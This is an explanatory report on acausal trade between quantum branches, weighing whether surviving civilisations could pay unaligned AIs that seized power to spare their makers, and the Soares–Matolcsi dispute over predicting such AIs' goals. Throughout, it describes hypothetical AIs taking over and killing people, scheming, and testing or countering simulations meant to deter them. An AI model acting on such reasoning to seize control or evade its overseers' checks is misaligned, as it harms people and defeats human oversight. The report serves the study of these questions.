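# Can surviving civilisations know what unaligned AIs value well enough to trade with them?

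## How trade between branches is supposed to work

Trade between branches is a proposed way of protecting people from an artificial intelligence (AI) that has already taken control of their world. It assumes the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps dividing into branches and every physically possible outcome happens in some branch. In some branches, people build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and keep control of their future. In others, the AI has goals its makers never intended and takes over, quite possibly killing them. The civilisations that kept control (the survivors) could spend part of their wealth on whatever those AIs want, in exchange for the AIs sparing the people who built them. Nothing can pass between branches, so each party would have to act on a prediction of what the other does. Much of the doubt about the scheme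 is about whether survivors can predict what an AI they will never meet would want.

### Branches and measure

Quantum mechanics gives each possible outcome of an event a number called its amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the probability of observing that outcome. On the textbook view, one outcome becomes real and the others vanish. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that all the outcomes occur, in histories that no longer affect one another. These histories are the branches. The squared amplitude is then a branch's weight, or measure, rather than its chance of becoming real, since all the branches are real. If an event has two outcomes with amplitudes a and b, then |a|² + |b|² = 1, and an outcome with |a|² = 0.9 has nine times the measure of its alternative. Anyone who cares about what happens in several branches needs some such weight, because there is no natural way to count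 branches.

Small quantum events can change which sperm reaches an egg, or the weather some weeks later. They can therefore affect who is born, who runs a laboratory and which government is in office when the first superintelligent AI arrives. If two branches share the same history up to 1980, an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, may take control in one of them, while in the other the makers succeed or are lucky enough to stop in time. The people in the two branches may share ancestors, languages and many of their memories.

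### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is exchange between parties who cannot communicate. Suppose that two lighthouse keepers live on islands with no boat, post or radio between them. One loves seabirds, and her island has the right soil for a rare orchid. The other loves the orchid, and his island has the cliffs where the birds nest. Each wants their favourite to flourish anywhere, even where they will never see it. A keeper who tends the other's favourite gives up 1 unit of what they value, and the other gains 10. If both do it, each ends up 9 units better off than if neither does. Each has also read a biography of the other that is thorough enough to let them usually predict what the other will decide.

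Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The first keeper cannot affect the second island, so she should neglect the orchids, which saves her 1 unit whatever he does. He reasons the same way, and both get nothing. Other theories also consider the link between her choice and his forecast of it, even though her choice does not cause the forecast. Suppose he tends the birds exactly when he predicts that she will tend the orchids, and his predictions are right with probability q. Tending the orchids then brings her 10q − 1 on average and neglecting them brings 10(1 − q), so tending is better if q exceeds 0.55. The forecast can be fairly poor, but it has to depend on what she would do. If he would tend the birds in any case, she does best by neglecting the orchids.

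Updateless decision theory goes further, requiring an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Anthony DiGiovanni, a decision theory researcher, and Wei Dai, who devised the updateless theory, discuss a standard case in the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A driver finds a stranded traveller and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her from a cash machine on arrival. Once he reaches the machine, he is safe and gains nothing by paying. But a traveller who would refuse to pay for that reason never gets the lift, so the updateless traveller pays.

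An AI that has taken over its branch already has the planet, and survivors in their own branch already have their lives, so both are in much the same position as the traveller at the machine. Each will keep its side of the bargain only if it doesn't treat learning that it won as a reason to back out. DiGiovanni rejects updatelessness because he cares about the world that turns out to be real and sees no reason to follow a policy that his later knowledge has made unattractive. Dai finds it odd that someone with those values would ever want to bind a later self who knows more. Dai no longer fully endorses his own theory, though he still thinks it better than any other specific one he knows. The objection is somewhat weaker for trade between branches, because the people in the other branch are as real as those keeping the bargain. A survivor who cares about them has a reason to do his part now,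 provided he accepts that his choice and the AI's are correlated even though neither causes the other.

Nobody knows whether an AI would accept that. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might well follow something like causal decision theory, which is one reason his own proposal has survivors simulate AI takeovers and reward the simulated AIs that spare people.

### Where the gain comes from

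Both parties can gain from trade when they value the same things differently. A person who controls thousands of planets loses little by giving up ten, and may care a great deal that his friends and their children survive in a branch where the AI won. Matolcsi would give ten planets for one Earth. The AI's gain is easiest to see if it wants as much of something as possible, so that twice as many planets are twice as good. It gives up one planet in the branch where it won and receives ten in the branch where the survivors won.

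Whether that leaves the AI better off depends on the measure of the branches. Assume for the moment that all unaligned AIs want the same thing. Let s be the measure of the branches where civilisation survives and u the measure of those where an AI has taken over. Sparing its makers costs the AI a share c of its resources, which is the price, and the survivors offer a share r of theirs. If the two sides have similar resources, the AI gains when

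s × r > u × c.

If people survive in a fifth of the branches, by measure, and an AI takes over in the rest, the survivors must offer the AI more than four planets for each one it gives up, so an offer of ten is a good bargain for it. If people survive in only a twentieth, the survivors must offer more than nineteen, and ten is too few. Lucius Bushnaq reaches the same scaling in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (the full comment is in the copy on the mirror site GreaterWrong). He expects the share that people can secure to shrink in proportion to their chance of winning, however many simulations the survivors run.

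An AI might give up very little by sparing the Earth, since one planet is a negligible part of what it could reach by expanding. It would lose more from a year's delay, because distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach and rival civilisations might be expanding too. Matolcsi estimates that the delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. If the people now alive divided the survivors' universe equally, about 80 of their shares would equal that amount, though he grants that the survivors would have to offer more to allow for the odds of survival and leave the AI a profit. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thinks the AI would give up more than this, because people left alive might build a second AI to challenge it, and an asteroid or some other accident would have more time to strike while it held back from using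 the Earth.

The survivors' measure is much harder to estimate than the price, which is a serious weakness in the scheme. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in the same discussion that people can't infer the measure from their own uncertainty. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving may only be unsure whether the technical problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, it is hard in nearly every branch that shares our recent past, and survivors may be extremely rare. His illustrative figure is 2⁻⁷⁵, roughly one part in forty thousand billion billion. At that ratio, the survivors could offer their entire universe and still not get a single star in return.

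Survivors whose history split from ours last year are practically the same people as the dead and have every reason to care about them, but on Soares's view there may be almost no such survivors. There are more survivors from earlier splits, but they have less of a bond with any particular lost world and many more lost worlds to divide their resources among. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that recent splits matter more than Soares suggests, because quantum chance settled some 35 years ago whether Soares would be born. If Soares's work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, then very few bits of chance change the probability of takeover by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares replied that 75 well-placed quantum coin flips starting fifty years ago would very likely have been enough to change the outcome, but guessed that 75 starting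 today would not. The measure of survivors who branched off within living memory therefore remains very uncertain, but the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ is no reason to treat it as practically zero.

Habryka calls this kind of trade a potential multiplier on success. Surviving civilisations can share the benefits of their success with branches that failed, so there is little to share if very few branches succeed.

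### How the idea developed

Rolf Nelson raised the first known version in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, and worked on it that autumn on a blog. The title of the blog's 29 December entry, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), refers to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate if it goes ahead with his plans. Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the duplicate. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should let this deter him.

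Nelson applied the idea to AI with a puzzle. Alice can build a friendly AI. Bob would try to, but would mistakenly build one that seizes the world to protect its reward signal. Nobody can tell which of them is competent, so they toss a coin for the job. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of Bob's AI, feed it exactly the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it leaves people reasonable freedom. Bob's AI therefore cannot tell who won. Seizing everything earns it 1 if Bob won and 0 if Alice did, while leaving people alone earns it 0.999 in both cases. It should leave them alone if it assigns a probability of more than one in a thousand to Alice having won. If the coin is a quantum one, Alice's world and Bob's are two branches, and the puzzle has the same structure as the later proposal.

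From this Nelson developed the Open Promise. People would pledge now that, after superintelligence arrives, they will ask an AI which promise would have been best to make, and then keep that promise if doing so takes no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. He thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but worth pursuing given the stakes, and he listed ways it could fail. For instance, the AI might destroy the world before considering simulations, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation.

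In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for the general effect where an AI that suspects it is in a simulation behaves as it thinks the simulators would reward. He expected the effect to be strongest on AIs with modest goals that a small amount of resources could satisfy. In a 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares responded to the hopes that had grown around such ideas. He argued that an agent following an updateless theory cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and feels no goodwill towards others who reason as it does. Many of the ideas he criticised were hopes for a large share, such as half the universe, or plans to compensate the AI with what it had itself handed over.

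Matolcsi wrote his post in reply to these arguments. He accepts them but says they miss a more modest offer, in which people ask for one planet and give several in return from branches where they won. Nelson's scheme threatened the AI with shutdown as well as promising it rewards. Matolcsi wants even an uncooperative AI in a simulation to be glad it was created, partly so that no AI has reason to treat the offer as a threat. As he acknowledges, the proposal involves no trick, despite the post's title. People in the branches where they won give up planets so that people in the other branches can keep one. Habryka would go further and drop the simulations, which he regards as a distraction from the trade.

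### Would survivors pay?

Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance because he distrusts the person he may become. He describes the commitment as "my current self yelling at my future self". He now fears for everyone he knows, but a million years after a happy outcome, with his friends safe, he might think only of the good lives he could fill the same ten planets with.

Wei Dai doubts that the yelling would bind anyone. He thinks people today can't force their successors to act, just as an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that the adult would probably honour the vow if it claimed only a hundred-millionth of his money. Dai was not persuaded, because people today value each extra dollar less as they run out of good uses for it, whereas successors who want as many good lives as possible would value every planet equally. Buck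 Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, advises against committing for a different reason. He finds acausal trade "potentially really scary" and would promise only to think the argument through carefully after superintelligence arrives, and to act on it if it still seems good. Matolcsi agreed that a blanket promise would be unwise while nobody knows how to handle blackmail between such parties. He proposed a narrower promise to go ahead unless serious new drawbacks appear or the balance of benefits and drawbacks turns out very different from how it looked in 2024.

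The trade probably doesn't need a firm commitment. Greenblatt thinks one matters only under fairly narrow assumptions, and another commenter, avturchin, observes that an AI unsure whether survivors will pay could put the chance at one half and still find the deal worthwhile. In the inequality above, a probability w of payment multiplies the left-hand side, so at even odds the survivors must offer twice as much, which they can afford because the price is near one hundred-millionth. Dai's doubt would rule out the trade if survivors converged on a morality under which nothing was worth buying, or if they forbade the minority who disagreed from spending their own shares. The rest of this report assumes that neither happens, that survivors have an appreciable measure, and that enough of them are willing to pay.

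### What a deal needs

Besides being willing to trade, each side must expect the other to exist. The survivors must believe there are branches where an unaligned AI took over, and the AI must believe that some civilisation like the one it overthrew survived in another branch.

Each side must also be able to predict whether the other will reciprocate, and act on that prediction. If survivors would give every AI what it values, including those that killed everyone, they give no AI a reason to spare people.

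For the trade to work, the AI must keep sparing people long after it is powerful enough to do anything it likes with their planet, and the survivors must be able, and morally willing, to make what the AI wants.

Each side must also know what the other values. This looks easier for the AI, which has encountered people and can draw on their extensive writing about wanting to stay alive. The survivors have never encountered the AI. They know that they built a different one, or built theirs differently, but they have to infer what this one wants. Soares objects that the AI in one lost branch might want paperclips while the AI in another wants giant gold obelisks. A planet of obelisks is worth nothing to an AI that wants paperclips, so if it foresees that the survivors will build obelisks, it has no reason to spare anyone.

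## The case that survivors cannot tell whom to pay

### Paperclips and obelisks

Soares first raised this objection in 2022, in the comments under his own post on decision theory, after a reader asked whether branches where humanity succeeds could trade with branches where it fails. He thought the question assumed too simple a picture, in which, say, 1% of humanity's branches survive and the AIs in the other 99% all make paperclips. He expected something more like 1% surviving, 1% making paperclips, 1% making giant gold obelisks, and so on. Survivors would then, in the words Matolcsi quotes, "have a hard time figuring out exactly what killed their brethren", and would have many more AIs to deal with.

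A long list of goals would not by itself ruin the deal, because survivors who knew the list could spend a ninety-ninth of their payments on each goal. AIs would hold each goal in only a ninety-ninth of the lost branches, so no AI would get a worse offer than in the simple picture. Soares similarly thought survivors might set aside a few stars for a mixture of likely goals and obtain an asteroid for people in many branches, though he didn't rate the chances highly.

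Survivors waste effort on any goal on their list that no AI has. If they plan for a million goals and the AIs that took over hold only a hundred of them, almost nothing the survivors build is useful to anyone. In comments on Matolcsi's post in 2024, Soares explained why he expected survivors to be wrong by a much larger factor.

### Who would be paying

He first asked who would pay for the people of one particular lost Earth. In his view, the closest survivors are very rare, and more distant ones have more lost worlds to divide their resources among. The most distant are other species that evolved intelligence. Many of those may survive, but they have "rather a lot of fools to pay for".

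Survivors whose history split off a few generations ago also can't easily distinguish civilisations that existed and died from civilisations that never existed. Soares suspected Matolcsi had overlooked this.

In the many-worlds picture, every physically possible outcome happens somewhere, but branches differ enormously in measure. A history can look believable to an outsider and still have next to no measure, because almost nothing leads to it from the universe's initial state. A survivor who spends resources on a civilisation with such a history is trading with practically nobody.

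Soares showed what the difficulty costs by first leaving it out. Suppose that one branch in a billion contains a much wiser civilisation, which survives and wants to save everyone, while the rest resemble Earth and die. The wise civilisation tosses 30 quantum coins. These have 2³⁰ possible results, slightly more than a billion, and it assigns one dead civilisation to each result. Every result occurs in some branch, so every dead civilisation gets its turn. If the wise civilisation then spends a millionth of its resources on the one it has drawn, each dead civilisation receives

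10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵

of a universe. Soares writes that this leaves one part in a quintillion, which would be 10⁻¹⁸. The slip makes the payment look a thousand times smaller than it is, and it doesn't affect his point, since he thought even the smaller share would "keep the lights running". A share of 10⁻¹⁵ amounts to nearly 40 million stars.

So survivors could be as rare as one in a billion and still pay for a planet, provided they had a list of the civilisations that died. But they have only a list of civilisations that might have died, and Soares used two images to explain why he thought that list would be much longer.

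### Plausible histories and actual ones

The first image is a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner, then released, and spread out long ago. A physicist measures its pressure and temperature and has to say where every particle is now and how fast it is moving. She can easily find an arrangement that fits her measurements by scattering the particles at random with a suitable range of speeds. But if she runs that arrangement backwards in time, the gas stays spread out, because only a tiny fraction of the arrangements that fit her measurements would gather in the corner.

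Soares doesn't give the fraction for the gas, but if the corner took up an eighth of the box, it would be (1/8)ⁿ for n particles. With ten particles, about one arrangement in a billion has the right past. With 25, it is one in 2⁷⁵. Soares imagines a mole of gas, which has about 6 × 10²³ particles.

A physicist who knows the laws of motion perfectly can still learn little about the past if she hasn't measured the exact positions and speeds of all the particles, because that is where the traces of the past now lie. Survivors similarly know physics, their own history and the large-scale state of the universe. From these they can invent any number of plausible histories of the twentieth century that lead to an AI that wants obelisks, but they have no simple way to check which of them happened.

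Matolcsi suggested that, if necessary, survivors could let life evolve on a distant planet and watch until it built an AI. Soares replied by returning to the gas analogy. If the physicist guesses how the particles were arranged ten minutes ago, when the gas was slightly more compressed, and calculates their motion since then, she removes almost none of her uncertainty. To remove most of it, she would have to start near the beginning, which for survivors means the big bang. Soares doubted they would have the resources for that, since it might require simulating a good part of the quantum multiverse through 13 billion years.

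His second image is a disk covered with thin, wiggly curves. The curves represent histories with appreciable measure, and the blank space between them represents histories that merely look plausible. Anyone can stick a pin into the disk at random and draw a new curve through it that resembles the others. But if the existing curves cover a millionth of the disk, only about one pin in a million will hit one of them.

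The gas shows how the information gets lost, and the disk shows what then happens to the survivors' payments. The disk also suggests why ordinary evidence might not help much. Survivors may be sure that the dead were human and built their AI in the twenty-first century, which narrows their search to one small patch of the disk. But if curves run all over the disk, that patch is also a mixture of curve and blank space, and most pins will still miss.

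The gas analogy fits the universe poorly in one respect. The gas had a single starting arrangement and has a single arrangement now, so the physicist is uncertain only because they don't know what those arrangements are. But quantum events spread the universe's measure over a vast number of histories that all exist, so the curves may cover much more of the disk than the gas analogy suggests. Soares wrote only that this is how the physics looks to him.

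### Counting in bits

The survivors divide their payments according to their forecast of how common each kind of unaligned AI is. The true distribution is how common each kind really is, weighted by measure. Soares's argument depends on how much wider the forecast is than the true distribution, which he expresses in bits, where one bit is a factor of two.

Suppose that physics produces a thousand kinds of AI, all equally common, and the survivors' forecast is spread evenly over a million kinds that include those thousand. Only one payment in a thousand then goes to a kind of AI that exists, because the other 999,000 kinds in the forecast don't exist. Since a thousand is about 2¹⁰, the forecast has ten leftover bits. With eleven, half as much would reach a kind that exists. The survivors also can't say which of the thousand took over in a given branch, but that does no harm, because all thousand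 exist.

A civilisation could reach roughly 2⁷⁵ stars, so at 75 bits, trading away a whole universe would buy only one star. Leftover bits count towards this threshold just as a shortage of survivors does. Soares stressed that the number was not an estimate of humanity's odds.

His own estimate has two parts. If one in a billion of the branches related to ours survives, that costs about 30 bits. Then there is the forecast. His best guess was that a distant branch of humanity, even after spending the resources of whole stars on improving its forecast, would still have 50 or more leftover bits. The total is

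30 + 50 = 80,

which is five more than the threshold. Since 2⁵ is 32, the survivors' whole universe would buy a thirty-second of a star.

That margin is narrow for an argument based on guesses. The Sun has about 330,000 times the Earth's mass, so even 1/32 of it has about ten thousand times the Earth's mass. An AI that cared only about quantities of matter, and lost nothing else by sparing people, could profit from the deal at 80 bits.

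However, Soares thought 50 leftover bits was very generous. He thought survivors could easily end up with 1,000 and called this "a super reasonable guess", though he said he was very uncertain about the whole matter. With 1,000 leftover bits, about one part in 10³⁰¹ of the payments gets through. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if surviving civilisations were as common as dead ones, they could not pay an AI the equivalent of a single atom.

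### Too few, or too ignorant

The 80 bits combine two separate claims, that there are too few survivors (30 bits) and that the survivors know too little (50 bits). Soares often argued for both at once, but at these values neither alone is enough to defeat the trade. If survivors were one in a billion but had a perfect forecast, their universe would be worth about 35 trillion stars to the AIs they wanted to pay. If they were as common as the dead but had 50 leftover bits, it would be worth about 34 million stars. Ignorance alone would defeat the trade only if there were far more leftover bits, as in the guess of 1,000.

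The best reason for taking the two claims together is that they reinforce each other. The people who would know exactly which AI to pay are those who had its code. But Soares points out that by the time people have that code, it is too late for nearly all of them. "Those are dead earthlings", he writes. Earlier splits leave more survivors, but those survivors know less about what the others built.

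Soares is less clear about what the survivors don't know. At various points he refers to their uncertainty about the entire quantum multiverse, about which civilisations fell, and about what the AIs prefer. These uncertainties could differ enormously in size. Two civilisations with entirely different histories might still build AIs that want the same thing, and it wouldn't matter to a payment which of them had existed. The gas example makes 1,000 bits look like a modest guess for uncertainty about histories, but a deal depends only on uncertainty about goals, and Soares gives no figure for that.

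### The dispute over rarity

Matolcsi and Greenblatt concentrated on the claim that survivors are too few. Matolcsi could not believe that the outcome was settled to within one part in 2⁷⁵ over a period as short as five years. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the production of advanced chips, or the president of El Salvador might legalise experiments with designer babies and the experiments might work. The figure can be right only if every such route to survival fails in all but a vanishingly small share of branches.

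He also applied the figure to Soares's own career, which depends on the same quantum chance as his birth. If all the quantum chance of the past fifty years can change the probability of a good outcome by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's work can't change it by more than that. Matolcsi concluded that someone who believes this should give up on AI safety and buy malaria bednets, which save a calculable number of life-years.

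Soares replied by asking why the degree of determination mattered. He argued that someone in a fully deterministic universe, not knowing whether it would survive, shouldn't abandon it just because the outcome was already fixed, since their own work helps fix that outcome. In 2022 he had used the speed of light to illustrate the difference between a person's uncertainty about survival and the share of branches that survive. There may be more than one chance in a billion that something can travel faster than light, but that doesn't mean one photon in a billion does.

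Matolcsi accepted the distinction but thought it missed his point about the size of the effect. If the measure of success a year from now is 2⁻⁷⁵, the luckiest tenth of branches can average at most ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². Luck also affects how much work gets done. Each year, someone as important to the field as Soares might die, fall seriously ill or lose their career to scandal, and Matolcsi found it hard to put the chance below 0.1%. He reckoned a branch at the 90th percentile of luck contains at least a hundredth of a year more work by such people than the median branch. A full year of that work could then lower the risk by at most 2⁻⁶². He granted that this might still be worth doing when the stakes are astronomical, but if the measure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻⁷⁵, he would prioritise malaria instead.

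Greenblatt extended his argument about Soares's birth to the past ten years. He spread the same risk reduction of one part in ten billion over a twenty-year career, so one week of Soares's work would lower the risk by about one part in ten trillion. About ten bits of chance, acting through the weather for example, could decide whether Soares falls ill and so whether he works one more week. The reduction from that week is billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

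Soares could also have defended his work by saying that his choices are correlated with those of people in other worlds where the outcome really is undecided. Matolcsi anticipated this defence and argued that if the correlation is strong enough to justify the work, it should also be strong enough for people here to enter an insurance contract with those same people. Soares thought this kind of correlation very weak when the survivors are distant, just as a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building deserves almost none of the credit, even if he thinks he would do the same if he were big enough.

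Soares conceded that in some worlds he finds plausible, the chance of success from today is far higher than 2⁻⁷⁵, and that these are the worlds in which his choices matter. He had meant that figure to apply to people at the very end, who have already heard "the thunder of the self-replicating factories".

The malaria argument therefore works against the view that survivors are vanishingly rare whatever the world is like, but not against the narrower view that Soares settled on. A person can do safety work for the sake of worlds where the outcome is still open, and also believe that hardly anyone closely related to the dead survives in worlds where the problem is far too hard. Unfortunately, people in those harder worlds are the ones who most need rescuing.

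Matolcsi also conceded that survivors could be common enough to justify safety work but too rare for the trade. If one branch in a billion survives, the survivors' entire universe can compensate an AI for losing at most a billionth of its own. A year's delay could make the AI lose up to a hundred-millionth, or ten times as much. If sparing people requires a year's delay, the survivors can no longer fully compensate the AI beyond about 27 bits, far short of the threshold of 75. Greenblatt made much the same point about a survival rate of one in ten billion.

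### A wider pool of payers

Greenblatt looked for more payers among other species. He assumed that evolved life controls about 1% of all measure and would spend a millionth of its resources on saving strangers from their AIs. The resulting hundred-millionth would just cover the year's delay. Soares was willing to assume the 1% for evolved life in general. He doubted that humanity does that well, even counting every branch that has split off in the past 12,000 years, and he expected most species to spend the money on their own lost relatives.

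Greenblatt thought insurance would give survivors a reason to help strangers. Suppose three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. If every planet promises a thousandth of its future resources to rescue the others, everyone dies only when all three lose control, which happens one time in eight. Soares objected that competent species would soon work out which members of the pool were bad risks, just as nobody would share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at the age of ten, before his first cigarette, and that an updateless agent keeps to the agreement it would have made then.

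They also disagreed about whether the failures would be independent. Greenblatt argued that more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that look about as competent as ours should survive, even if the difficulty of building a superintelligent AI that does what its makers want turned out to be in the hardest tenth of possibilities. That would be enough to rescue the others, and his guess for the survival rate in those cases was 30%. Soares thought it quite possible that the problem is beyond every civilisation like ours, so that they all fail and none is left to rescue the others. Neither had any data on other civilisations, and the disagreement comes down to how hard they think the problem is.

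A wider pool makes payers less rare, but they would probably know less about whom to pay. A species that shares no history with humanity would have to forecast the goals of AIs built by people it has never met. In this exchange with Greenblatt, Soares asked how such a distant partner could tell that humanity had died "rather than some other plausible-looking human civilization". Soares later withdrew the part of his argument that rests on leftover bits, after Matolcsi offered him a bet on it.

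## The case that sampling possible AIs is enough

Matolcsi thought Soares's objection about paperclips and obelisks did not apply to his plan, because survivors who followed it would never have to work out what an AI wants. They would give planets to the simulated AIs that left people alone, and each AI could use its planets as it liked. This is like thanking a stranger with cash instead of guessing what gift he would enjoy.

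### How the plan works

The plan begins once the survivors control a large part of the universe and have superintelligent AIs to help them. They spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating many societies that are about to build superintelligent AI. Each simulation has to convince a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet had time to build far more powerful successors. If computer simulations aren't good enough, the survivors can let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars and monitor it with tiny robots. Matolcsi doubts they would need to do this.

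In some of these worlds an unaligned AI takes over. In exchange for what it is offered, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. Then, before it becomes much cleverer or better informed, it must rewrite its own code so that it can never harm them. It must also let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to keep them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.

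The timing matters because an AI in an original branch will not stay uncertain about whether it is in a simulation. As it spreads through space, it seems less and less likely that anyone would simulate so large a world, and the AI grows confident that it is not in a simulation, but by then it has already committed itself. The stranded traveller could have solved his problem in the same way, by arranging for the cash machine to pay the driver automatically before he got into the car.

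The AI may take a long time to rewrite its code reliably, since it has to solve the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needs. He thinks it would lose little by doing this work, because a sensible AI would want to solve alignment anyway before building anything cleverer than itself.

Before it has bound itself, the AI must not test whether it is in a simulation. It could test this by building a successor clever enough to see through the deception, by colonising space so that the survivors have to simulate much more, or by running enormous computations. Nelson (2007) recorded a similar worry about his own scheme from a correspondent, who suggested that an AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to find out whether its world had a limited supply. Under Matolcsi's rules, the survivors stop any simulated AI that tries this,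 and it loses its reward. Nobody can stop an AI in an original branch, but it doesn't know that it is in one when it decides whether to take the risk.

If the AI behaves well, the survivors' own AIs check that the change to its code will hold. The survivors then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it may use freely as long as it does not torture sentient beings. If it behaves badly, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

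An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gains ten planets by sparing people if it is simulated, and loses one if it is not. It should therefore spare them if it thinks its chance of being simulated is more than one in eleven. The survivors can raise that chance by running more simulations. Suppose civilisation survives in a fifth of branches, by measure, and an unaligned AI takes over in the rest. If each surviving civilisation simulates twenty takeovers, there are five simulated takeovers for every original one, and a young AI that counts simulated and original takeovers equally should put its chance of being simulated at five in six. Matolcsi grants that such counting may not be valid in an infinite universe. He would then rely on real planets with fake skies, since he finds it hard to see why they would have less measure than the Earth.

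Matolcsi would start from the ten planets and deduct some for people killed during the takeover. He would give the AI two planets if it did no more than leave some human population permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone but scanned their minds and kept them running in a virtual world. He would add another ten for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't object to. He expects the deductions to have little effect while the AI is still fighting for control, because a slightly better chance of winning a universe is worth far more to it than a few planets.

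### Paying without knowing the goal

If survivors hand planets over to the simulated AI instead of building things on them themselves, the AI can build what it values. The survivors then need to understand its goal only well enough to be sure that they are willing to support it.

Surviving civilisations can also study the AI before deciding what to offer it, which helps if it has little use for planets. Some AIs might want only to go on existing, to protect their reward signal, or to finish one large but limited task. Matolcsi would offer such an AI security. It would have a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared people, and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them needlessly. It would be certain to survive if it handed its world to a successor that shared human values and was bound to protect the original AI. He later agreed that this last offer was likely to fail, partly because it would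 not work on an updateless AI, but he kept it in case the first AI to take over reasons differently.

Rewarding AIs for what they do after a takeover could encourage takeovers. To prevent this, Matolcsi would also reward a highly capable AI that decided not to scheme and let its makers train its original goals away. The survivors would keep a copy of it from before the training, revive the copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as much as they reward an AI that seizes power and gives it back.

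These rewards go to AIs that the survivors created. The AI in a lost branch receives nothing there, so the plan has to give it some other reason to spare its makers. If it cannot tell whether it is simulated, sparing people is a good bet, as explained above. If it cares about the total number of paperclips, wherever they are, it has a different reason, provided that some of the simulated AIs also want paperclips. Whether enough of them do depends on how the survivors choose what to simulate.

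### Why variety need not spoil the deal

Matolcsi dealt with this in a footnote to his post, where he considered trade between branches without relying on the AI's doubts about where it is. Suppose that in every hundred lost branches, by measure, sixty of the AIs want paperclips, thirty want obelisks and ten want tungsten cubes. Survivors who faithfully simulate a thousand takeovers will get about six hundred AIs that want paperclips, three hundred that want obelisks and a hundred that want tungsten cubes. If all of these AIs spare people, each receives the same payment. The AIs that want paperclips have then given up 60% of the planets spared in the lost branches, and about 60% of what the survivors pay goes to making paperclips. The shares match in the same way for obelisks and tungsten cubes.

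If each goal turns up in the simulations about as often as it does among the AIs that really took over, each kind of AI faces the same bargain as it would if every AI wanted paperclips. This holds however many goals there are.

Sampling can account for even very rare goals, because survivors exist in many branches and each civilisation simulates its own sample of AIs. Suppose each civilisation simulates a thousand takeovers, and only one AI in a million has a particular goal. Any one civilisation will almost certainly miss that goal, but about one in a thousand, by measure, will find an AI that has it and give resources to that goal. Averaged over all the branches, the goal still gets its share. This is the same kind of lottery as Soares's thirty quantum coins.

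In a comment on Matolcsi's post, avturchin took this reasoning much further. He imagined trying to resurrect a dead person by filling a computer file with random data. The chance of describing the right person is practically zero, but so many copies of the experimenter are doing the same in other branches that, between them, they should produce about one correct copy. By the same logic, a wrong model of one AI is a correct model of another, so survivors needn't worry about modelling the wrong one. Only the chance of surviving matters, which he put at about 10%. He concluded that survivors should offer ten planets for each one spared, which is just above the nine they need to exceed at those odds.

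His argument works only if the wrong models still describe something that exists. Most random files describe nobody, just as most of Soares's pins land in the blank space between the curves. Running the process that produces unaligned AIs is a far better method than filling files at random, and Matolcsi's case for proportional payment depends on survivors being able to run that process well.

Matolcsi worried in the same footnote that he might have got the argument wrong, because "acausal thinking is hard". If he had, he said, people should go back to the original plan with simulations, where he couldn't see what Soares's objection would amount to. But the two arguments share a weak point. An AI knows its own goal, so if it could work out that survivors hardly ever simulate AIs with that goal, it would have reason to think it was not in one of their simulations.

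### Simulating or predicting

Habryka wanted to drop the simulations and end Matolcsi's post after the passage that explains the plan as acausal trade. If each side can predict the other well enough, the number of copies anyone runs should make no difference. Matolcsi accepts this for an updateless AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI would value a million simulations that yield ten planets each the same as a single prediction followed by a transfer of ten million planets.

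Soares argued in the comments on Matolcsi's post that the simulations would not influence other AIs either. He considered an AI that cares about the experiences of all its copies, simulated or not. He argued that survivors who create a great many copies and make their comfort depend on good behaviour are threatening the AI, and that a sane reasoner ignores such threats, because nobody has a reason to threaten someone who is sure to refuse. The plan would then work only on an AI that is irrational in precisely the right way. Soares thought people were about as likely to build such an AI as one that shares their values. Matolcsi hoped to avoid the charge of making threats by making even uncooperative AIs glad to exist.

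Bushnaq pointed out in a comment on the same post that an AI could answer with simulations of its own. Suppose people win in one branch in a thousand and run a million simulations each time, an average of a thousand per branch. An AI that has taken over could run 100,000 simulations of its own early days, using little compute for each. A young AI would then be about 99% confident that it was not in a simulation run by people. Bushnaq doubted that such an arms race would happen, because a sensible AI would choose whatever policy led to the most paperclips overall.

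The simulations that use few resources would in any case be less effective than they look. If they are short and nobody rewards the young AI at the end, nothing it does in them matters to it, and it can ignore them when deciding. That leaves a thousand simulations run by people for every original takeover, so sparing people is still the better choice. To change this, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated selves for refusing to spare anyone. Matolcsi thought it would have trouble offering more than people would, because some people would give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would not give more than one planet to gain one.

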